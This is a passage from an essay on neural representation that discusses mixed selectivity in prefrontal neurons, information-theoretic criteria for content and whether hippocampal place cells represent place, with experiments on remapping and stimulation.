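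The comparison counts against one kind of random wiring, in which signals pass in a single direction from inputs to prefrontal cells. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* used a random network whose units also connect to each other, and found the opposite mismatch. Without noise, most of the network's units showed every kind of selectivity tested, whereas in recordings from the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, fewer cells showed two-way interactions and fewer still showed three-way ones. The selectivity expected from random wiring therefore depends heavily on the circuit and its noise. Lindsay and colleagues also had no recordings from before training, so they inferred the effect of learning from the trained state alone. Wójcik and colleagues later recorded during learning, and they too found cells that started out close to random and became more structured.

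### Why the origin of mixing matters for content

According to several theories, a state's content depends on its biological function, and many philosophers explain function by history. In their view, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to preserve it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but selection preserved them because they pump, so making noise isn't one of their functions.

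Suppose a cell fires fast only for object B under rule 2. If learning preserved this response because a downstream circuit used the combination, the cell's function is to indicate "B and rule 2". If learning instead preserved the cell for its response to B, and rule signals reach it only by an accident of wiring, its content is "B", and it is in error when it stays quiet for B under rule 1. If nothing preserved either response, the cell has no content on these theories. A recording of its firing rates would look the same in all three cases.

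Evidence that mixing is useful doesn't settle which case is real, because a trait can be useful without having been preserved for its usefulness. A random origin doesn't rule out a function either, since selection can preserve the effects of random mutations. A cell whose mixture arose by chance could acquire a function if a reader began to rely on it and the resulting behavior earned rewards that strengthened the connection. The Hebbian rule that Lindsay and colleagues used strengthens connections between active cells whatever the consequences for the animal, so it isn't a process of this kind. The shift toward reward-predicting combinations that Wójcik and colleagues observed is better evidence that learning preserves mixtures for their usefulness, though they couldn't follow individual cells.

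Evolution might also have favored diverse wiring in general without favoring any cell's particular mixture. Somewhat similarly, the immune system produces a huge variety of antibodies largely at random, and the cells that make a particular antibody multiply only after it binds to something. If mixed cells are similar, their diversity has a function from the start, but a given cell has no function, and so no content, of its own until learning has preserved its response for some use.

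## What counts as evidence that a neuron represents something?

Researchers rarely know why learning or evolution preserved a cell's response, so they support claims about representation mainly with recordings and experiments. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, which Stephan Pohl, Wei Ji Ma and six colleagues published in final form in 2026, sorts this evidence into four kinds. A response can be sensitive to a feature (it carries information about the feature), specific to it (little else changes the response), invariant to other features, and functional (the brain uses the information). Pohl and colleagues present these criteria as a summary of what neuroscientists already look for and leave defining representation to philosophers.

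### Measuring the information in a response

The first three measures come from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a variable is. If the variable takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A yes-or-no variable that is "yes" a quarter of the time has an entropy of only 0.81 bits, because anyone who always guesses "no" will usually be right. The conditional entropy H(r|s) is the average uncertainty about r that remains for someone who knows s. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing s reduces the uncertainty:

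I(s;r) = H(r) − H(r|s)

The mutual information between a neuron's response r and a stimulus s is zero if the two are independent. Knowing r reduces uncertainty about s by as much as knowing s reduces uncertainty about r.

Now let s be the feature of interest, n some other feature and r the neural response. Pohl and colleagues define

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

invariance to n = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

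Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each range from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is 1 if an observer could infer the feature s from the response r without error, and specificity is 1 if s accounts for all the variation in r. Invariance is 1 if changing another variable, n, while s stays the same does not affect r. Researchers usually estimate sensitivity from the accuracy of a decoder, which predicts s from r. They estimate specificity with a model that predicts r from s.

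Sensitivity alone is a poor guide to what a response represents. Information about a feature can't increase along a causal chain, so the retina's output is at least as sensitive to the kind of object in view as the later visual areas that depend on it. Populations in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual region, stand out because they are highly specific to the kind of object and invariant to details such as its orientation.

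There is no formula of this kind for functionality, because it concerns causes. Activity might spill over into a brain area that plays no part in the task, and that area's responses would then correlate with both the stimulus and the behavior. The best evidence comes from changing the neurons' responses directly. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion, which biased monkeys toward reporting motion in that direction.

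### Scoring two mixed cells

Suppose two noiseless cells respond to two independent variables, x and y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One cell fires only when x and y are both 1. The other fires when exactly one of them is 1 (exclusive or).

The "both" cell fires a quarter of the time, so H(r) is 0.81 bits. When x is 0, the cell never fires. When x is 1, it fires half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(x;r) is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. Dividing by H(x), which is 1 bit, gives a sensitivity of 0.31, and dividing by H(r) gives a specificity of 0.38. The cell's invariance to y is 0, because once x is fixed, all the remaining variation in its firing comes from y.

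The "exactly one" cell fires half the time whether x is 0 or 1, so its sensitivity to x is 0. But when y is known, the cell's firing determines x, so its sensitivity to x given y is 1.

| Measure | Fires when both are 1 | Fires when exactly one is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to x | 0.31 | 0 |
| Sensitivity to x, given y | 0.5 | 1 |
| Specificity to x | 0.38 | 0 |
| Invariance to y | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity to the pair (x, y) | 1 | 1 |

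These scores count against saying that either cell simply represents x. They also show that a cell can have zero sensitivity to a variable and still be relevant to it. An experimenter who recorded x but not y would find no relation between x and the "exactly one" cell. Pohl and colleagues conclude that this cell represents the exclusive-or of x and y, since its sensitivity and specificity to that feature are both 1. More generally, they write that a response with mixed selectivity "will be specific only to the combination of these features".

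The remark is true, but "combination" can mean either the pair of variables or a more definite content, such as "x and y are both 1". In the bottom row of the table it means the pair, so any noiseless cell that depends only on x and y will score 1, including a pure cell that fires whenever x is 1. To identify a more definite content, a researcher has to look for a feature to which the cell is both perfectly specific and perfectly sensitive.

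Such a feature always exists for a noiseless cell, because the researcher can list the conditions in which the cell fires and call the list a feature. A cell that fired for object B under rule 2, and also for object A whenever the room was cold, would score perfectly for "B under rule 2, or A in a cold room" and could never be wrong about it. This is the disjunction problem again, and the three information measures can't solve it without some independent limit on which features to consider.

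The scores also depend on how often each condition occurs. If y is 1 on 90 percent of trials instead of half, the "both" cell's sensitivity to x rises from 0.31 to 0.76, and the "exactly one" cell's rises from 0 to 0.53, though neither cell has changed. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and don't think natural conditions are always the right ones. Researchers often choose unnatural stimuli to separate features that usually occur together.

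Mutual information also fails to detect some misrepresentations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first they reach left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where those things are. But their visual responses carry as much information about location as anyone else's, because a consistent reversal loses no information.

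### When the mixture might be the content

Research on number shows that the four kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. Some neurons in the parietal cortex respond to how many items are in a display. There is good evidence that the brain uses these responses. Magnetic stimulation of parietal areas impairs people's processing of number, and monkeys stopped responding to number when researchers inactivated number-sensitive neurons.

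Invariance is harder to establish. Several experiments found that parietal responses to number didn't depend on low-level visual features, or on whether the items were seen or heard. But in one brain-imaging study, the number that an area preferred changed with the size of the items, and in another, activity in overlapping areas depended on both the value of a written numeral and its physical size. Perhaps these areas represent a general quantity that mixes number with size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that both sets of findings could be explained if the cells represent such a mixture most of the time and represent number specifically only when a task requires it. On that view, a response to two variables can have a single content that is neither of the variables the experimenter named.

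### What researchers count as a representation

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, add purpose to the list. In their account, a neural representation correlates with its content, has a characteristic effect on behavior, and serves a goal through that behavior. The preprint that preceded it, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), explains why correlation isn't enough. Many animals flee from a dark shape that grows quickly in their field of view. The neural activity behind this response correlates with a pattern of light, but researchers generally assume that it represents something dangerous, which a pattern of light isn't. The purpose of the behavior, escaping predators, connects the activity to the danger.

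The preprint also required that a representation play its causal role exclusively, a condition that is not among the three aspects listed in the 2022 abstract. If either of two parallel populations could drive the behavior, neither would count as *the* representation. Few mixed cells would pass this test individually, since so many others carry overlapping information.

Working scientists seem unsure what counts as evidence that a neuron represents something. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey of researchers about imaginary experiments in which brain activity responds to faces or other images. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the activity "represents" the stimulus, is "about" it, "identifies" it, "carries information" about it, "responds" to it or "processes" it. In all, 736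 people completed the survey, and the analysis covered the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among them who met the inclusion criteria.

A very large majority in each discipline agreed that cognition involves representations. Yet neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity in the examples represented anything. They were more comfortable saying that it responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps.

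Favela and Machery also varied the examples:

- It made little difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area.
- When the area responded only to faces, and not to houses as well, participants agreed more with the six descriptions overall. For "represents" in particular, the effect was significant among psychologists but not among neuroscientists.
- Showing that the area belonged to a larger network for recognizing faces had no detectable effect on whether participants said that it represented faces.
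- When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the idea that it had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less reluctant.

The faces-and-houses example is the closest the survey came to a mixed response, and it suggests that neuroscientists have no settled rule against calling such a response a representation. Favela and Machery infer that the concept is imprecise. A neutral answer might instead mean that the example left out something important. Someone who thinks representations must be used could reasonably have stayed neutral about activity that merely responds to faces, but then the example with the larger network should have changed that person's answer, and there is no sign that it did. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker offers a further explanation: the network example conveyed that the activity has effects within a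 larger system, but not that it has a purpose it could fail to serve.

Vilarroya's *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (2017) surveyed authors on what they meant by the term and found roughly as many definitions as replies, although nearly all agreed that a representation involves something neural and something in the environment. In *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that this ambiguity is unavoidable for now, because the concept is meant to help explain abilities such as memory and perception, and nobody yet knows whether the explanations will depend on single neurons, networks or something else. Their argument gives researchers a reason to tolerate a vague term, but it doesn't help them decide between two specific claims about what a cell represents.

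### Why recordings can't choose between rival contents

Suppose a neuron responds to pictures of faces. One neuroscientist thinks it represents faces, another ovals, and a third noses. They would normally settle this by showing the subject ovals that aren't faces, faces that aren't oval, and noses alone. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023) argue in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?* that this method can give absurd results.

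Their main example is the retinal ganglion cell, which sends signals from the eye to the brain. Neuroscientists agree that each of these cells represents light from a particular direction. But people who press on a closed eye see spots of light, which suggests that pressure activates the cells too. If the hypothesis that best predicts a cell's responses were always right, these cells would represent both light and touch, which no neuroscientist believes. Similarly, alcohol affects the vestibular system, which provides the sense of balance, but nobody thinks this system represents how much someone has drunk.

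Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neuronal data alone can conclusively decide between two claims about what a neuron represents. More recordings would confirm that the cells respond to pressure but would not settle whether that response is part of what they represent. The same applies to a neuron that responds to long, thin shapes. If its role is to help an animal avoid danger, it may represent snakes, and its response to a garden hose is a mistake. If its role is to describe the visual scene accurately, it represents elongated objects, so responding to the hose is correct.

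Behavior may not settle the question either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch. It moves toward whichever receptors are active, so both inputs cause the same behavior. But if its ancestors tended to find food in well-lit places, and moving toward touch never brought a similar benefit, we might call these light receptors and treat their response to touch as a side effect.

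A defender of the information measures could reply that people seldom press on their eyes. In ordinary life, light accounts for nearly all the changes in retinal firing, so the cells' specificity to pressure would be close to zero. That reply works for the retina, but the rarity of a cause isn't a reliable sign that the response to it is a side effect. Most of the dark shapes that make an animal flee may be harmless. Predators would then be a rare cause of the neural response, even though they are the reason the animal has it.

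### The difficulty with biological function

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein think neuroscientists dismiss a neuron's response to pressure on the eye because they believe the eye is adapted for vision. Biological function therefore determines which of the rival contents the neuron represents. Facts about function are empirical, but researchers have to look for them in evolution, learning and the animal's environment as well as in recordings.

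There is no clear-cut way to discover a function. A function must contribute to survival and reproduction, which rules out some candidates, such as the heart's thumping noise, but usually leaves several. Neuroscientists disagree even about the function of the primary visual cortex, one of the most studied parts of the brain. Baker, Lansdell and Kording list proposals that it produces sparse codes (possibly to save energy), that it supports object recognition, and that it helps establish how certain the animal can be. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warn against "just-so stories", which present a trait as the product of natural selection without evidence.

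Philosophers disagree about what makes something a function. Backward-looking theories explain a function by the trait's history, while forward-looking theories explain it by what a component currently contributes to the goals of its system. Forward-looking theories easily account for new functions, but they need a way to determine which systems have goals and how to handle conflicts between a system's goals.

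The difference between backward-looking and forward-looking theories matters for mixed cells in laboratory animals. Natural selection can't have favored a response to object B under rule 2, because none of the monkey's ancestors performed this task. A backward-looking theory has to rely on learning during the monkey's life, or on the idea that evolution gave some neurons the function of acquiring functions. Suppose the experimenter drops the rule after the monkey has learned the task, so that only the object matters. A backward-looking theory implies that the cell still represents "B and rule 2" until further learning changes it, while on a forward-looking theory its content may already be just "B".

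### Is the second variable content or a side effect?

The prefrontal neuron that Asaad and colleagues recorded might respond to the rule without representing it, as with pressure on the eye. The cell would then represent the object, and its dependence on the rule would be a side effect of its wiring. The reply based on rarity doesn't help here, because the tasks alternated and each rule applied for long blocks of trials. The monkey needed to know the rule, but that doesn't show that this cell represents it, since the monkey may have tracked the rule with other cells.

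The rule could also determine whether the cell represents the object, just as a power switch determines whether a fuel gauge shows anything. It would then be neither content nor a side effect. Pohl and colleagues note that a response may carry information about a feature only in some tasks because the brain represents that feature "only when it has to".

The cell would then represent nothing when object B appears under rule 1, so its silence would be neither correct, as it is if the content is "B and rule 2", nor an error, as it is if the content is "B".

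Recordings made during learning can provide some evidence. As the monkeys in the experiment by Wójcik and colleagues learned, information about the shape's irrelevant width faded, but information about the rewarded combination did not. The early responses to width are therefore plausibly side effects, and the combination is more likely to be something the neurons represent.

A more direct test would be to activate the mixed cells artificially under rule 1. If the monkey then acted as though it had seen object B but kept following rule 1, this would suggest that later processing treats the activity as a sign of the object alone. If it acted as though rule 2 were also in force, it would be more plausible that the cells represent the combination of object and rule. As the sea creature shows, either result would still need to be combined with evidence about function. Such results would also be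 hard to obtain. Baker, Lansdell and Kording point out that most ways of perturbing neural activity are too coarse to separate the effects of one component of a representation from those of the whole.

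## Do hippocampal place cells represent place?

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe and is important for both memory and navigation. The name "place cell" implies that these neurons represent only place, but many of them also respond to other things, so they raise the same question as the mixed cells of the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have also activated small groups of place cells selected by their place fields, which provides evidence about how the brain uses their activity that the prefrontal recordings lack.

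### The first place cells

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, describe recordings from 76 hippocampal units in 23 rats on a small raised platform. Eight units fired only, or fastest, when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and faced a particular direction. The clearest example was silent even in the right position unless a hand was holding the rat lightly but firmly across the back, and the hand had little or no effect in other positions. Another unit, recorded a hundredth of a millimeter away, responded to anything that moved in front of the rat, but mainly when the rat was in one range of positions.

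These cells had nonlinear mixed selectivity by the definition used for prefrontal neurons. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky nevertheless proposed that the hippocampus provides the rest of the brain with a "spatial reference map". In this map, a cell's activity would specify both which way the rat was pointing relative to landmarks and what it was seeing or feeling at the time.

*Investigating neural representations* (Bechtel, 2014) traces how this became a claim about place alone. In a 1976 study, O'Keefe let rats run on a three-armed maze and found that 26 of 50 cells responded mainly to location. The report no longer mentioned direction or touch. The arms restricted which way a rat could face, and nobody was holding the rats, so these two parts of the original conjunction hardly varied. Even then, 6 of the 26 cells fired most when the rat failed to find food or water where it expected them and began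 to sniff around.

In their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, O'Keefe and Nadel drew on findings about place cells, brain rhythms and brain damage to argue that the hippocampus holds a map of where things are relative to each other, rather than relative to the animal, and that animals use it to work out new routes. Neighboring cells don't have neighboring place fields, so the connections between cells, rather than their positions in the tissue, would have to encode how the places are related. The philosophical paper *Neural Representations Unobserved* denies that anyone has yet observed a structure of this kind in neural activity. A cell could represent a place without belonging to a map, but the map theory requires place cells to do both.

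### Is it place, or something found there?

A cell with a place field might be responding to a smell or a sight that the animal meets only in that spot. O'Keefe checked for this in 1976 by turning off the lights and replacing an arm of the maze with another of the same size. The cells kept firing in the same places. O'Keefe and Conway (1978) then surrounded a maze with a curtain and controlled four cues inside the curtain. Some cells depended on one or two of the cues, but others kept their fields as long as any two of the four remained.

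A cell of the second kind isn't selective for any single cue. "This place" is a simpler description of what it represents than a disjunction of the six possible pairs, and it also covers a later result that Bechtel recounts. In 1987, O'Keefe and Speakman removed the cues after the rat had seen them and made it wait before it went to find food. The cells kept firing in the appropriate places, even when the rat had to take a detour. Since the cues were gone, the cells must have depended on something the rat remembered.

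Researchers can also infer an animal's position from the activity of its place cells. In 2000, Jensen and Lisman reconstructed a rat's position on a straight track from 38 hippocampal neurons recorded at once, using both the number of spikes and their timing. While a rat moves, electrical activity in the hippocampus rises and falls about 6 to 12 times a second, and a place cell fires earlier in each successive cycle as the rat crosses the cell's field. Including this timing improved the reconstruction's accuracy by 43 percent. If the brain uses the timing too, the vehicle of the content includes spike timing as well as firing rate.

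A single place cell is a poor guide to position outside small enclosures. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, recorded from rats foraging in a standard cylinder 76 centimeters across and in a box 1.8 by 1.4 meters. In the larger box, place cells had several firing fields each. A burst from one cell was therefore consistent with several positions, and only the joint activity of many cells could identify the right one. A single cell seemed to represent "the animal is here" partly because researchers first studied these cells in small enclosures.

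It is also unclear what "here" is relative to. Bechtel describes an experiment by Muller and Kubie in which rats explored a gray cylinder with a white card on its wall. When the researchers moved the card 90 degrees around the wall, all but one of the place fields moved 90 degrees with it. The cells were now systematically wrong if they represented positions in the laboratory, but right if they represented positions relative to the card. Recordings of the cells don't settle which description is correct, since both predict the same firing.

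### What happens when researchers activate place cells?

Decoding shows that information about position is present, but not that the animal uses it. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether mice use it in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. Mice with their heads held still ran along a two-meter virtual track. To get sugar water, they had to stop in a reward zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. The researchers imaged about 600 neurons per session, of which about 140 had place fields on the track. They used light to activate a chosen group of cells whenever the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track, before it reached the reward zone.

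When the targeted cells had fields in the reward zone, the mice licked more at the stimulation point, as they normally would in the reward zone. On average, only about 15 of these cells responded to the light. Activating cells with fields near the start of the track didn't increase licking, but it made the mice more likely to run past the reward zone than in the reward-cell sessions, which suggests that they had misjudged their position. Activating a larger number of cells without place fields had no detectable effect on licking, so general excitation probably doesn't explain the result.

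This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't establish what the cells represent. Cells with fields in the reward zone are active when the mouse slows down and licks, and cells with fields near the start are active when it runs fast and seldom licks. Activating the first group could have produced licking because the cells represent the reward zone, represent an expected reward, or help to trigger the action. The overshooting fits the place interpretation somewhat better, since it happened after the stimulation had ended, but a lingering tendency to keep running would look similar. A stronger design would use two places where the animal performs the same action and gets the same reward, and test whether activating the cells for one of them sends the animal there.

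An earlier experiment came closer to this. De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) stimulated a reward pathway in the brain whenever a place cell fired during sleep. After waking, the animal was more likely to visit that cell's place field. Nothing about the place itself was present during the pairing, and the animal responded by going there rather than by performing an action already tied to the location. However, Robinson and colleagues point out that the stimulation probably also rewarded activity in other neurons across many parts of the brain that tended to fire with the place cell. The experiment therefore connects the place to a wider pattern of activity that includes the cell.

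Stimulation can also change the cells it is meant to test. Robinson and colleagues found that place fields shifted toward the middle of the track, where they had stimulated. *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* reports that stimulating an individual neuron for 300 milliseconds each time a mouse reached a chosen virtual location could give the neuron a place field there. A newly created field correlates with a place as well as any other field does, but it has not had time to help the animal find anything. Under theories that base content on a history of usefulness, the cell would therefore not yet represent the place.

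### Remapping

Remapping occurs when place cells fire differently after a change in an animal's surroundings or task. O'Keefe and Conway found that 15 of 34 cells had place fields both on a platform and in a T-shaped maze, and that a cell's field in one had no obvious relation to its field in the other. For example, a cell could fire near a corner of the platform and halfway down an arm of the maze, and two cells with neighboring fields in one environment could have distant fields in the other.

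Bechtel credits Leutgeb and colleagues with bringing some order to the many experiments on remapping by distinguishing two kinds. In global remapping, the place fields move, as they did when the researchers moved a rat between identical enclosures in different rooms. In rate remapping, the fields stay where they are but the firing rates within them change, often by a factor of ten. This happened when the researchers changed the shape or color of the enclosure but kept it in the same room. Leutgeb and colleagues proposed that the set of active cells encodes the place, while their firing rates encode other facts about the situation.

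A cell that undergoes rate remapping has nonlinear mixed selectivity for place and enclosure. Suppose it fires at 20 spikes per second when the rat is in its field in a square box, 2 when the rat is in the same part of a round box, and 0 elsewhere in either box. Its interaction term is 2 − 20 − 0 + 0 = −18. The shape of the box affects the cell's firing only when the rat is in the field, just as the rule affected the prefrontal neuron's firing only when a certain object was on the screen.

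Remapping can be abrupt or gradual. Wills and colleagues trained rats in a square enclosure and a round one, then gave them a series of intermediate shapes. Most of a rat's cells switched from the "square" pattern to the "round" one at the same step. Leutgeb and colleagues changed the shape in a similar way and found that cells changed gradually. The training may explain the difference, because Wills and colleagues' first two enclosures also differed in color and material. In other experiments, some cells remapped while others recorded at the same time did not.

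### Plans, objects and sounds

A place cell can fire at different rates on different visits to the same place. Wood and colleagues (2000) recorded from rats that alternated between left and right turns in a T-shaped maze. Many cells that fired on the central stem did so at different rates depending on whether the rat was about to turn left or right. Since the rats alternated, the coming turn was the opposite of the previous one, so the difference in firing could reflect a plan, a memory or both.

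Bechtel describes a related experiment by Pastalkova and colleagues, in which rats had to run in a wheel between trips through a maze. Place cells were even more active in the wheel than in the maze, although the rats stayed in one place. The firing pattern predicted which arm a rat would choose next, even when it chose the wrong one. If a cell's firing in the wheel represents the rat as currently in a place field somewhere in the maze, that representation is wrong. The activity more plausibly concerns where the rat will go or what it remembers.

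Objects and smells also affect when place cells fire. One of the cells that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded in 1971 fired whenever the rat sniffed at its own water dish, but not at another dish. When they covered the rat's dish with a glass beaker, the cell fired on the rat's first visit, less on the second, and then not at all until they removed the beaker. Robinson and colleagues list later studies in which place cells also encoded the identity of an object, the passage of time, or whether an experience was good or bad.

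Overlapping groups of hippocampal cells carry information about different navigational variables. *Multiple types of navigational information are independently encoded in the population activities* reports recordings from the dentate gyrus, an early stage of hippocampal processing. From these cells, researchers could decode a mouse's position, speed and direction of movement in an open enclosure, and both its current and its future side in a T-shaped maze. The groups of cells carrying each kind of information overlapped but were statistically independent. In mutant mice with memory problems, information about position and the future turn was impaired, which suggests that a defect can damage some of the information and spare the rest. Stefanini and colleagues (2020) had earlier found a similarly mixed code in the same region, where a cell's tuning to position poorly predicted its contribution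 to decoding position.

The most surprising results come from a task in which the animal didn't need to go anywhere. Aronov and colleagues (2017) trained rats to hold down a lever while a tone rose from 2 to 22 kilohertz, and to release it once the tone reached 15 kilohertz. The tone rose at a different speed on each trial, so a rat couldn't succeed by timing. According to O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, 40 percent of cells in CA1, the main output region of the hippocampus, were active at some point in the task, and 5.5 percent fired at a particular frequency. Together, the cells covered the whole range of frequencies, although the rats only had to recognize the top of it. Most of the cells didn't respond when the rats merely heard the same sound, but they tended to respond, more weakly, if a reward followed it. *Brain Bases for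 Navigating Acoustic Features* notes that many of the frequency-tuned neurons were also place cells, or grid cells, when the rats moved around. (Grid cells, which are common in the neighboring entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations arranged in a regular triangular pattern.)

O'Keefe and Krupic object that Aronov and colleagues didn't take the rat's location into account. They found five studies of responses to sound, three that accounted for location and two that didn't, and they argue that hippocampal cells appear to respond to simple sounds when researchers ignore location. A rat working at a lever is always in roughly the same place, so the experiment can't show whether a cell tuned to 10 kilohertz would respond to that frequency elsewhere. The cell may respond to it only near the lever. Even so, the cells responded to different frequencies during the task, and the rat's position can't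 explain differences in firing that occur while the position stays the same.

### Map, memory, task space or by-product?

O'Keefe still holds that place is primary. In 1976 he suggested that signals from a navigation system gate a cell's other inputs, so that a sight or sound can excite the cell only when the animal is in the right place. This accounts for the hand on the rat's back and for rate remapping. It would be wrong if researchers varied place and sound separately and found cells that responded to a sound wherever the animal heard it. It would also be weakened if animals could navigate normally with their place cells scrambled. Jeffery and colleagues (2003) tested something like this by changing an enclosure so that all the recorded place cells remapped. The rats' success on a spatial task fell from 91 to 70 percent but stayed above chance. Jeffery and colleagues concluded that the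 cells don't determine where rats go. Others, cited by Bechtel, emphasize the drop and suggest that other brain areas account for the remaining success.

Howard Eichenbaum and colleagues argued in 1999 that the hippocampus relates the elements of remembered events, and that place is only one of those elements. This view predicts the behavior of the cells on the stem of the T-shaped maze, because a left-turn trial and a right-turn trial are different events in the same place. It also fits the severe amnesia that hippocampal damage causes in people. It would count against the view if cells encoded location in detail when location was irrelevant to what the animal had to remember, but did not encode the events that were relevant. Place fields in rats that are only foraging may not be such evidence, because a foraging rat could well benefit from remembering where it has already looked.

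A third view is that the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex can represent any continuous space that matters for a task, with physical space as the most familiar example. *The hearing hippocampus* lists human brain-imaging studies that found signs of grid-like activity for social hierarchies, smells and word meanings, though most measured it only indirectly. The drop in tuned cells when a rat no longer controlled the tone supports this view, because the rat was no longer navigating through frequencies. The view would lose support if the frequency tuning disappeared when the rat did the same task in a different spot, because the cells would then be tuned to a location. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* raises another possibility, that the brain reuses its organization of space for frequency because people associate higher tones with higher positions.

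The fourth view is that place cells may not be special. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love moved a simulated agent around a virtual room and fed its simulated views to artificial networks built to recognize objects. Many units met criteria that neuroscientists use for place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, even in untrained networks with random connections. A linear decoder could recover the agent's position from the units, and it did nearly as well after the researchers removed the units most like place cells. They conclude that such cells may arise in any sufficiently complex system and may have no special role in navigation. *Time Makes Space* (2024) also describes place fields that emerge without being built in, but in networks that encode a continuous stream of sensory experience.

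In comments published with the paper by Luo, Mok and Love, *eLife*'s reviewers object that real place cells keep firing in the dark, whereas a unit driven by images should not. They also point out that few of the networks' spatially tuned units were tuned to place regardless of which way the agent faced, unlike in the hippocampus. One reviewer adds that the evidence for place cells has never been limited to tuning, and cites stimulation experiments by Robinson and colleagues and by de Lavilléon and colleagues. Luo, Mok and Love reply that their networks are a null model of what researchers should expect to find without any spatial system, not a model of the brain.

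The networks are useful as a null model. They show that place fields are easy to produce, so finding them in some cells is weak evidence that those cells are for navigation. The by-product view can't as easily explain why activating about 15 place cells changed where a mouse licked, while activating a larger number of cells without place fields did not. Place fields could also arise as a by-product and be used later, just as a randomly wired prefrontal cell can acquire a function. More direct evidence against the view would be a comparison showing that the brain has more place cells, or more reliable ones, than a purely visual network would produce.

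### Why Bechtel thinks the attribution does explanatory work

Some philosophers think that talk of representation adds only convenience to neuroscience. Frances Egan regards descriptions of content as a gloss on a theory about computations. William Ramsey argues that many so-called representations are just states that certain stimuli cause and that then cause other states. Bechtel replies that researchers attributed content to place cells at the start, not afterward, and drew their questions from that attribution.

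O'Keefe's proposal that place cells represent the animal's location gave researchers a reason to ask which cues the animal uses to locate itself, how that information reaches the hippocampus, and how other parts of the brain use it. For decades they moved cue cards, darkened rooms and reshaped boxes to test which cues mattered. Their search for the source of the information led to the entorhinal cortex, where they found grid cells in 2005. They also connected place cells with cells tuned to head direction, which could help an animal keep track of its position as it moves. Bechtel thinks these experiments would be hard to understand unless their goal was to find out what the cells represent. He also argues that we should expect representations in the brain because it controls behavior, and a controller needs information about the things it controls and their surroundings.

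Bechtel argues that neuroscientists are committed to representations, but he explicitly doesn't address whether they are right. A mistaken hypothesis can guide years of productive research, and many of the experiments would make sense to someone who only wanted to know what makes the cells fire. Egan could accept the whole history and say that the gloss was unusually helpful.

The conjunctive findings create a more specific difficulty. Bechtel's argument supports the practice of attributing content to place cells, but researchers have changed the content they attribute. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky began with direction, touch and place together, and the 1976 study narrowed this to place. After the discovery of grid cells, researchers had to ask what place cells add to a map that already seemed to exist in the region that supplies their input. Bechtel reports the suggestion that they link the map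 to other information, such as what happened at a location. This is much closer to Eichenbaum's view than to the idea of a pure map. Bechtel can reply that inquiry should work by revision, and that researchers could revise the attribution only because they had taken it seriously. That reply defends the research program well, but it doesn't defend the claim that place cells represent place.

### Does "place in a context" save the claim?

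We can keep the claim that place cells represent place by saying that a cell represents a place within a given context. This works well for global remapping. A pixel on a phone can stand for a street corner in one city and a harbor in another, depending on which map is on the screen, without meaning "the corner or the harbor". Likewise, a cell with one field on a platform and another in a maze could represent one place in each environment, so its content need not be disjunctive.

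But something has to determine which map is in use. For the phone it is the rest of the screen, and for the cell it is presumably the other active cells, so the proposal already depends on the population. It also works best when the cells switch together, as they did in Wills and colleagues' experiment. When only some cells remap, or when they change gradually, there may be no fact about which map is in use, and so no fact about what the cell's firing means.

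Rate remapping raises a different problem, because different combinations of place and context can produce the same firing rate in a cell. The table gives invented firing rates for two pairs of cells with overlapping fields, with a rat at position P or Q in a square or a round box. In the even pair, both cells fire half as fast in the round box as in the square one. In the uneven pair, the first cell fires a tenth as fast in the round box and the second fires ten times as fast.

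| Position and box | Even pair | Uneven pair |
|---|---|---|
| P, square | (20, 10) | (20, 1) |
| Q, square | (10, 20) | (10, 2) |
| P, round | (10, 5) | (2, 10) |
| Q, round | (5, 10) | (1, 20) |

In the even pair, a rate of 10 in the first cell could mean Q in the square box or P in the round one. The two cells together distinguish these cases, because whichever fires faster indicates the position and their total rate, 30 or 15, indicates the box. It is therefore natural to say that the pair represents place and context separately.

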